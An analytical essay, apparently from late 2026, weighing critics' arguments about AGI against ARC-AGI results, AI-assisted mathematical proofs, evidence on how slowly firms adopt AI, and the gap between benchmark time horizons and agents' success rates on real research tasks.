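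So imitation helped where there were too many possible moves to explore blindly, and most jobs resemble StarCraft more than Go in this respect. But AlphaStar's 60,000 years are also a problem for Sutton, because they show that learning from experience alone was impractically slow with the methods of that time.

Sutton would have to concede part of his argument if a model whose weights never changed could do a varied job for a year and improve at it as a new employee does. His alternative, agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience, would also be in doubt if they couldn't match such a model after several years of well-funded work.

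### Marcus and explicit symbols

Marcus compares language models to a times table in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*. A table that stops at 12 × 12 is no help with 13 × 14. He grants that language models generalise to a modest degree, but points out that they were much better at multiplying four-digit numbers than longer ones. A child who has learned the procedure for multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length.

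Marcus's argument goes back to his work on small neural networks in the 1990s. A network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0, learns to always output 0 as the last digit. Given 1111, it outputs 1110. The rule "output = input" works for any number, because "input" is a symbol that can stand for anything. Marcus thinks reasoning depends on rules of this kind, and that a network trained on examples will not reliably find them.

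He therefore favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines a neural network with a program that manipulates symbols by explicit rules. His favourite example is AlphaGeometry. Its language model adds a point or line to a geometry diagram, and a symbolic engine deduces everything that follows. If that isn't enough for a proof, the model adds another.

In his 2024 essay, Marcus also predicted that the generative AI bubble would begin to burst within 12 months. In November 2026 Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*. That forecast was about markets, so its failure is weak evidence about symbols. His claim that the unreliability of these models "can never be solved" is the relevant one here, because it concerns the networks themselves.

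The combination Marcus recommends has done well in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how it works when a model writes proofs in Lean. A fuzzy statistical system makes suggestions, and an older, "hyper-literal" kind of program checks them. A coding agent that runs tests works in much the same way. But this success undermines the idea that language models are the wrong road, since adding a checker to a language model is ordinary engineering. Even if Marcus is right that the network alone will never be reliable, a system built around one could still become AGI.

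To refute his claim about networks, someone would need to show that a model can learn a new rule from small examples and apply it just as reliably to far larger ones, without a calculator, code or proof checker. The latest ARC-AGI results, in which a model invented its own symbols, are an early hint of this.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet set out his view in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Skill at a task tells you little about intelligence, he argues, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. What counts is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In slightly simplified symbols:

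I = average over tasks T of [ ω(T) × Σ p(C) × GD(T, C) / (P(T) + E(T, C)) ]

The sum is over curricula, C, the possible courses of training for a task, each weighted by its probability p(C). ω(T) is the value placed on reaching a given level of skill. GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples don't reveal. P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E for the relevant experience it gained while learning.

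On a task with a difficulty of 0.8 and a weight of 1, a system that reaches the required skill with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3 scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 2. A second system with the same priors that needs experience of 0.7 to reach the same skill scores 0.8 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 1. An ordinary benchmark would rank the two equally because they reach the same skill.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Chollet defines them through the length of the shortest possible program for a solution, and no general procedure can find that length. The ARC-AGI puzzles are his practical substitute.

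Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The pairs all follow the same rule (for example, every enclosed shape turns yellow, or the largest object slides to the wall), and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet's team made a different rule for each puzzle and kept the scoring puzzles unpublished, so a model can't succeed by recalling answers. The rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with short games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and work out what counts as winning.

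| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 0% in 2020; GPT-4o, 5% in 2024 | o3, 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation; several models, 98.5% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | o3, about 3% | GPT-6.2, 95.8% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | GPT-5.5, 0.4%; GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% in July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness |

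Most of the scores for 2026 come from *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. By November it listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and the best Google and Anthropic models above 97%. It gives one figure per model and uses Astra's higher score, so these scores may also come from runs that used the companies' own memory features.

Each version of the test lasted less time than the one before. GPT-3 and its successors took four years to go from 0% to 5% on the first version, while OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 62.7% on the third in about two months, under comparable conditions. It has evidently become much more difficult to design a test that is easy for people and hard for language models.

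### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter. The two harnesses differed in what information the model could retain.

Models like Astra reason privately before each move. The Standard harness doesn't carry that reasoning over to the next move, so the model has to reconstruct its plan using only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and, when the record gets too long, replaces the older material with a summary, which is called compaction.

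OpenAI had found this effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time, which discarded private reasoning after every action and the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored only 48%, because the scoring penalises wasted moves even when a player eventually wins.

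Memory affected Astra's score more than thinking time did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. TNW also admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the Standard harness.

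The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, but 99.9% seems fairer for judging whether a language model can learn an unfamiliar game. This is because the adapter contains no knowledge about the games, and human players keep their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to win using only its own notes, which is a reasonable demand of a system that would have to manage long projects. A test that Strands Agents ran itself suggests that the harness can matter even more. The company reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its agent software, against 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

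### What Chollet has conceded

Chollet has changed his mind in public before. When o3 passed ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, he called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models lacked (Willison, 2024). He has since stressed how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. By his account, as Willison quotes it, a system that failed the test had almost no ability to handle the unfamiliar, and passing shows only that a system has some.

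Chollet gave up the idea that no system built on language models could adapt, but he kept his view that bigger models alone would not be enough. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he says enthusiasm for scale blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence. He credits the progress since 2024 to test-time adaptation, in which a system modifies itself or its approach while working on a problem, and he expects future systems to combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) still said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

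Astra's results led ARC Prize to make a further concession. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize had expected that AI would need many more actions than people even when it won. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls this a "material milestone" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. It also says that Astra isn't AGI, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world.

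In its notes, Astra turned each game into a compact algebra, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the moves to make. Nobody had built that notation in, and in the ARC Prize harnesses Astra had no tools for running code. A language model thus produced simple versions of the world models LeCun wants and the symbols Marcus wants. This weakens the claim that language models can't form either, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so in every setting, because the games are much tidier than a real place such as a kitchen.

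Chollet's benchmark leaves out part of his formula. ARC-AGI-3 counts how much experience a player needs inside the game, but not what went into the model beforehand, which might include an enormous amount of practice on similar games. The formula counts that earlier training as priors, and larger priors lower the score. Astra could therefore beat people at ARC-AGI-3 and still be far less intelligent than they are by Chollet's definition. That may well be true of Astra, but it means a perfect score on his own test can't refute him.

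Chollet offered a better criterion in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Suppose ARC Prize published a fourth version of its benchmark in a new format, and a model that had finished training before the version was designed matched human players on the first day. If the same happened with the fifth version, Chollet's position would be hard to defend. If models took several years to match people on a new benchmark, that would be good evidence for his view.

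### Whether the mathematics of 2026 contains new ideas

Critics have long suspected that language models only rearrange what people have already written. In October 2025, according to SoylentNews, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom pointed out that it had only found published solutions that he, Bloom, didn't know about. LeCun mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. A month later, Bouchard asked why, after language models had been trained on trillions of tokens, nobody could name one correct and novel idea from them in any field.

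That was a reasonable question at the time. The results of 2026 are much harder to dismiss, although their reliability varies.

| Result | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, OpenAI | May | Generally treated as settled |
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | September | Mathematicians have yet to validate it |
| About 700 results released together, OpenAI | October | Mixed; OpenAI has withdrawn some |
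| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude | 20 November | Formally verified; no Clay prize so far |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude | 20 November | Not covered by the official certificate |
| New approaches to quantum gravity and to the Standard Model, physicists with Astra | November | Still under discussion |

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough checking. A Lean proof can be valid but prove the wrong theorem, so the checkers first had to confirm that the proof's final line stated the Riemann hypothesis. They could compare it with an independent formal statement that Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written for Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Checks with two separate tools showed that the statements matched, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*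 (2026).

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, and certified it the day after its release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance before it awards its prize, so the lack of a prize isn't a sign of doubt.

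Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. The main evidence for their origin is the note Alpöge published with the proof, which Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes at length. He says that he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude supplied the decisive step.

The step draws on an analogy with function fields, a neighbouring area where mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago. One method of proof is to build a function that is zero several times over at every point they want to count. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, so if each of N points accounts for m of them, N can't exceed d/m. The repeated zeros, or multiplicity, make the bound strong, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge says Claude replaced multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations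 that carry a highly symmetric function from one mathematical setting to another.

If he is right, this is more than diligent searching. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which quotes him, cautioned in the week after the announcement that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained such insights. Alpöge also works for the company that makes Claude, and admits he doesn't understand all of the argument.

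Claude had no finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on one without AI for almost 12 years and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. But his former supervisor Brian Conrad, who considers Masullo's draft credible, says it takes a completely different approach from Claude's proof, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Bouchard's claim that language models produce nothing new therefore looks untenable. His other point, that these systems need vastly more practice than people do, is unaffected.

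The proof is weaker evidence against the four main critics. Marcus can point to the use of Lean, a proof checker, and Sutton to the training by trial and reward. Chollet can say that the system adapted while it worked, and LeCun that number theory doesn't involve physical objects. They are all partly right, but Lean, the reward training and the adaptation were all added to a language model, the approach they said would not lead to general intelligence.

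It is also unclear how much credit the human deserves. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". A later model could try a comparable problem without human guidance. Mathematicians may learn something sooner from the proof they already have. If they can extract the theta-lift step, explain it in a few pages and use it to prove other theorems, Claude had an idea in the sense that mathematicians care about. If nobody can isolate such an idea, Claude may have succeeded more through persistence.

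## The case that AI will spread slowly, whatever its abilities

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect AI to change the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. Even a highly capable model is no use to a hospital or an insurer until someone builds a product around it and the staff learn to work with it.

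Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. They also don't predict that AI will stop improving. Their essay became more popular after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which puzzled them. They replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how many people support their view.

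### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages. The last two make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life. The examples in the table are from Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
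| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Costly errors; knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption by individuals | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to change habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation of firms, laws and norms | Extreme personalisation | Regulation; changes that many parties have to agree on |

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that invention takes two years, building a product three, learning to use it five, and reorganising around it ten. The whole process would take 20 years, or 18 if AI made invention instantaneous. Real stages overlap, and experience with a product leads to better products, but the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor give so little weight to the speed of research.

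"AI as Normal Technology" gives good examples of slow product development. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool had relied on doctors who had already spotted it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because errors on the road are dangerous, and developers could expand their tests only as fast as safety allowed. DeepMind's AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

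The last stage is the hardest to predict. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organisations that help firms adopt AI say that managers are unsure whether it will pay off and underestimate how much of the firm they will have to change.

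### What happened with the electric motor

The main historical precedent is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David studied. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and the machines had to stand where belts from the shaft could reach them. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, changed nothing else, and gained little.

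The big gains from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines along a production line. To do this they had to redesign their factories, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. They learned what worked by experimenting, industry by industry. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, the benefits were still hard to find in productivity statistics.

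The comparison explains why a better machine can be available for decades before it makes much difference, but it is less useful for estimating how long AI will take. Factory owners had good reason to put off replacing a sound building, whereas a firm can change its software in an afternoon. The firm may still need years to decide who is responsible for the software's mistakes, but there is no reason to expect that to take the same 40 years.

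### Why they think AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. A nuclear explosion was unmistakable proof that the bomb worked, and the bomb affected the war immediately. They expect AGI to have neither a clear moment of arrival nor an immediate effect.

They imagine a successor to OpenAI's o3 that can find any web page it needs and run any program. If someone asks it to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and beats everyone. It might meet several definitions of AGI and still fail at many jobs, partly because it couldn't learn from experience.

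They think defining AGI by its effect on jobs doesn't solve the problem. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so nobody can find out just by testing the AI in a laboratory. They conclude that people will only be able to recognise AGI in retrospect.

This is a fair criticism of some milestones in current forecasts. For example, it's hard to see how anyone could check that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI could take over nearly all remote jobs, except by letting it try. The criticism is weaker against the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), because an AI company could give such a system its research to do and see how well it did, without asking any other firm or regulator to change.

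### What firms have done so far

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can make a new feature available to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. A study in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

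Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods and services" in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated from the November 2025 results that the share of firms using AI, weighted by employment, had fallen to 11%. Some economists think the question was too narrow, because a manager might not count an assistant that drafts emails. The survey's defenders reply that only the government can reach a representative sample.

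The Bureau later broadened its question to cover any business function. Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). That rise is evidence of growing use, but the earlier gap between 11% and 18% is not, because both the question and the weighting changed between those two figures.

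| Who answered | What counted as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, Census Bureau, November 2025 | Producing goods and services, past two weeks | 11%, weighted by employment |
| US firms, Census Bureau, 2026 | Any business function | 22% |
| Small US firms, Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | Any use | 66% |
| Executives in four countries, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any AI technology | 69% |
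| Small and medium-sized firms, PYMNTS | At least occasional use | 74% |
| Graduates of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, August 2026 | Any use | 86% |

The Chamber of Commerce figure comes from Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had been through its own training, so they are probably keener on AI than most owners. Even so, only 18% of those who used AI said they had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). That is about 15% of everyone surveyed. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18% of AI users had adopted agents.

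The four-country figure comes from a survey of about 6,000 firms, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026. About 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but 60% expected no effect at their own firm. AI use was nonetheless spreading quickly. In Britain it rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year, according to *High hopes*, a commentary on the same survey.

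Most of these answers came before companies had much experience with the coding agents of late 2025, so McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, is more informative about agents. Among firms with more than $1bn in revenue, the share that were scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is consistent with slow reorganisation. But McKinsey's measure counts firms, not dollars, so it would also stay flat if the firms that already benefited were benefiting much more. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* is more favourable, with 44% of the firms describing the financial impact as positive and 27% having seen none so far.

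AI's effects should spread most easily in software, since programmers adopted AI early and can distribute their work instantly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

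Narayanan and Kapoor can easily explain this. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it, and faster coding doesn't speed up any of those steps. There are other, less gloomy explanations. Each release may contain more, or the extra activity may consist partly of small changes never meant to become products. People may also want only so many programs, which would limit downloads. Whatever the explanation, anyone who measured only the coding would have greatly overestimated how much new software reached users.

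### The replies

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had hardly discussed recursive self-improvement. An AI company can use AI on its own research without waiting for hospitals or insurers. Because it makes the tool, employs the users and can change their jobs, all four stages can happen quickly inside one firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI can't remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. It would still need expensive computing power, and some abilities may require data from contact with the real world. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That view is harder to defend now that METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI. But their original essay predicted that AI research would gradually become more automated, and a doubling isn't yet the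 sudden break they rejected.

In a footnote to their guide, they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce STABL, a research organisation that will study the prospects of recursive self-improvement, among other things. They still expect the pace of social change to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities.

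Another reply is that firms won't need to reorganise if AI can learn a job the way a new employee does. Firms regularly hire new people without reorganising, and AI agents might fit in as easily if they could read the files, ask colleagues questions and remember the answers. *Lab vs. Life* raises the related possibility that an AI with strong general skills would need little feedback from each field.

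Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that such drop-in workers will let firms skip careful testing and integration. One reason is that specifying a task takes a lot of work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Firms also need time to trust AI. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, Pethokoukis (2026) doubted that a new record for working alone would be enough to persuade American companies to hand over control.

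The drop-in worker is still the strongest objection to the electrification comparison. Factory owners gained little from swapping one engine for another because power was a small part of their costs. Wages are a large part of most firms' costs, so an AI that did existing jobs more cheaply could save them a lot before they redesigned anything. Whether this happens depends on solving continual learning and reliability. If those problems remain unsolved, firms will have to redesign work around the AI's weaknesses, and adoption will go through the slow stages Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

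Firms that adapt slowly may also lose out to new ones. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from Citadel Securities that self-improving technology doesn't imply self-accelerating adoption. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new firms drive out old ones. A start-up designed around AI has no old habits to unlearn. This could shorten the fourth stage considerably in software or marketing, but a new hospital would need the same licences as an old one.

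People who think diffusion is already fast usually point to revenue. Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, argued in late 2025 that AGI had slipped into the 2030s but adoption wouldn't be delayed, because the best start-ups were reaching $100m in revenue faster than ever. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has since grown far beyond that. Revenue is better evidence than user numbers, because paying customers presumably expect something for their money. But it can come mostly from a few heavy users, such as programmers, and McKinsey's results suggest that many buyers have yet to profit from AI.

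Narayanan and Kapoor are more dismissive of user numbers. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million, which they take as a sign that the first burst came from curious early adopters. The slowdown didn't last, though. According to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, weekly users roughly tripled between November 2024 and November 2025. Traffic to ChatGPT's website grew only 1.5-fold, so website traffic per user fell by half, but people may just have switched to the app.

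### If abilities rise quickly anyway

AGI could arrive early and still spread slowly. If Lifland and colleagues are right and a SAR arrives in 2027, air traffic controllers could still be using their old equipment in 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies directly only to definitions that require AI to have taken over actual jobs, such as AI Impacts' full automation of labour. It gives no reason to doubt a forecast about what an AI could do inside the company that built it.

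Their distinction between what an AI can do and what people have done with it would hold even if AI progressed very fast. So would many of the limits, especially where the law requires a human signature or an experiment on patients takes as long as the disease does. Their timescale of decades is much less certain. It is based on earlier technologies, which couldn't help design the products, write the training manuals or draft the new regulations. AI may be able to do all three. If it made invention instantaneous and the last three stages of the hypothetical example three times as fast, the total would fall from 20 years to six.

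Some critics also object to the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything before it. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes a similar complaint about an interview in which Narayanan described company heads handing most of their big decisions to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

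Kapoor and Narayanan did not intend their argument about slow adoption to cover misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson broadly accepts their view of the labour market but not their view of the risks, which he discusses in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). They reply that society should build up its defences instead of restricting what companies may release. But they grant that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt the technology. A criminal can use a new model to attack a hospital's computers on the day it comes out, while the hospital may need years to adopt the same model for its defence.

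## Do test results carry over to real research and work?

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of finishing software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay from November 2026, Naam reports that records from inside OpenAI and Google show agents succeeding 80% of the time only on jobs of roughly 16 and 9 minutes respectively. Some of that difference comes from comparing a 50% success rate with an 80% one, but Naam finds a large gap even when he uses 80% for both. Many forecasts of early AGI extrapolate from the trend in benchmark results, and if Naam is right, that trend is a much weaker guide to performance on real jobs than forecasters assume.

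Test results probably don't carry over fully to real work. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to check. At work, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, and goals change halfway through.

METR's suite has also become too easy to measure the best models precisely. METR can only estimate a model's horizon precisely if the model passes some tasks and fails others, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The confidence interval for its horizon therefore ran from 5 hours to 66, and Lee reports that METR staff warned people not to read too much into the figure. The suite can measure stronger models when it requires a higher success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to claims that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had broken METR's chart, because the model still failed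 plenty of tasks when the required success rate was 80% or 95%. This makes 80% the better level for comparing benchmarks with real work.

### What OpenAI and Google counted

OpenAI has published two sets of figures, each in a report titled *Research acceleration*. The first report appeared on 6 September 2026, and the second, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November.

The tasks in the September report were ones that OpenAI's research staff chose to give their coding agents. OpenAI grouped them by the estimated time a person would need, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" in the report means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

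Leaving out the uncertain cases could matter a lot. Suppose the classifier can't judge 30% of sessions, and agents succeed in 46% of the others. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the unclear sessions were failures, to 62%, if they were all successes. Benchmarks scored by a program don't have this problem.

In September, a task could count as a success even if a person had intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. That helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defined the intern as working under human direction.

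The November figures count only what agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI had updated its method by then, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two reports don't form a single series. Success also varied widely with the type of work. The next table covers 1 August to 18 October, with some rates from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and two from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

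| Work given to agents at OpenAI | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, all kinds | 69% |
| Analysis, all kinds | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

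Agents scored just under 80% even on the type of work they did best. Their low score for inference code is more surprising, because agents are supposed to be good at programming. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to fit into a large existing system, whereas a benchmark task usually comes with everything the agent needs.

An agent that fails two times out of three can still be worth using. If a job takes a researcher six hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, then at a 35% success rate each attempt saves 0.35 × 6 − 0.5 = 1.6 hours on average. If checking takes more than about two hours, the researcher would save time by doing the job alone. Checking can be slow because work that looks finished may contain mistakes that need substantial correction, according to TechRadar. Some OpenAI researchers described part of their agents' output as "AI slop" that needs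 close review before anyone builds on it at scale, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Google has published less. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's new model on 30 September, and Naam reports that the release included a chart of task success much like OpenAI's. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

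### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam wanted to know how the laboratories' own records compare with what benchmarks would predict. METR had no published time horizon for the newest models, so he used a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among the models METR has tested, each five ECI points go with a doubling of the 80% time horizon:

predicted horizon = reference horizon × 2^(ECI points gained / 5)

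A model ten points above the reference should therefore manage tasks four times as long. Naam compares these predictions with the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time in real use. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the reported value to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He gets about 9 minutes for Google, but without that adjustment, so the lower figure doesn't show that Google's agents are worse.

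He puts the benchmark prediction at 33 times the real figure for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, which implies predicted horizons of about 9 hours and 6 hours. By the same comparison, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long.

Naam thinks METR and the forecasters should now update, but he doesn't accuse them of dishonesty, because they had no data from real use when they built their models. He also claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% task length rose far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

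Whether the gap is growing matters more for AGI forecasts than how large it is. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stays constant and task lengths double every four to seven months, AI would reach the benchmark's present level on real work 20 to 35 months later, which would delay the forecasts without invalidating them. If the gap keeps widening, the benchmark trend can't be used to predict when anything will happen outside the benchmark.

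### Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate

The rates OpenAI published in November allow a rough check. METR's success curve has two unknowns, so two success rates are enough to fix it. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes) gives these task lengths:

| Success without intervention | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
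| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At 50% success, the task length doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's recent and long-run trends. At 80%, it would take about 19 months to double. The same data can therefore suggest rapid progress or near-stagnation, depending on the success rate chosen. The October curve is flatter because agents gained proportionally more on longer jobs, and on a flat curve, agents reach 80% success only on jobs much shorter than those they complete half the time.

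This result is close to Naam's 16 minutes, but partly by luck, since he started from a lower reported value and adjusted it upwards. The 80% lengths are also uncertain because they lie far below the two bands that fix the curve, so an error of a few points in either rate would change them a lot. Fitting the curve to shorter jobs as well would make them more reliable.

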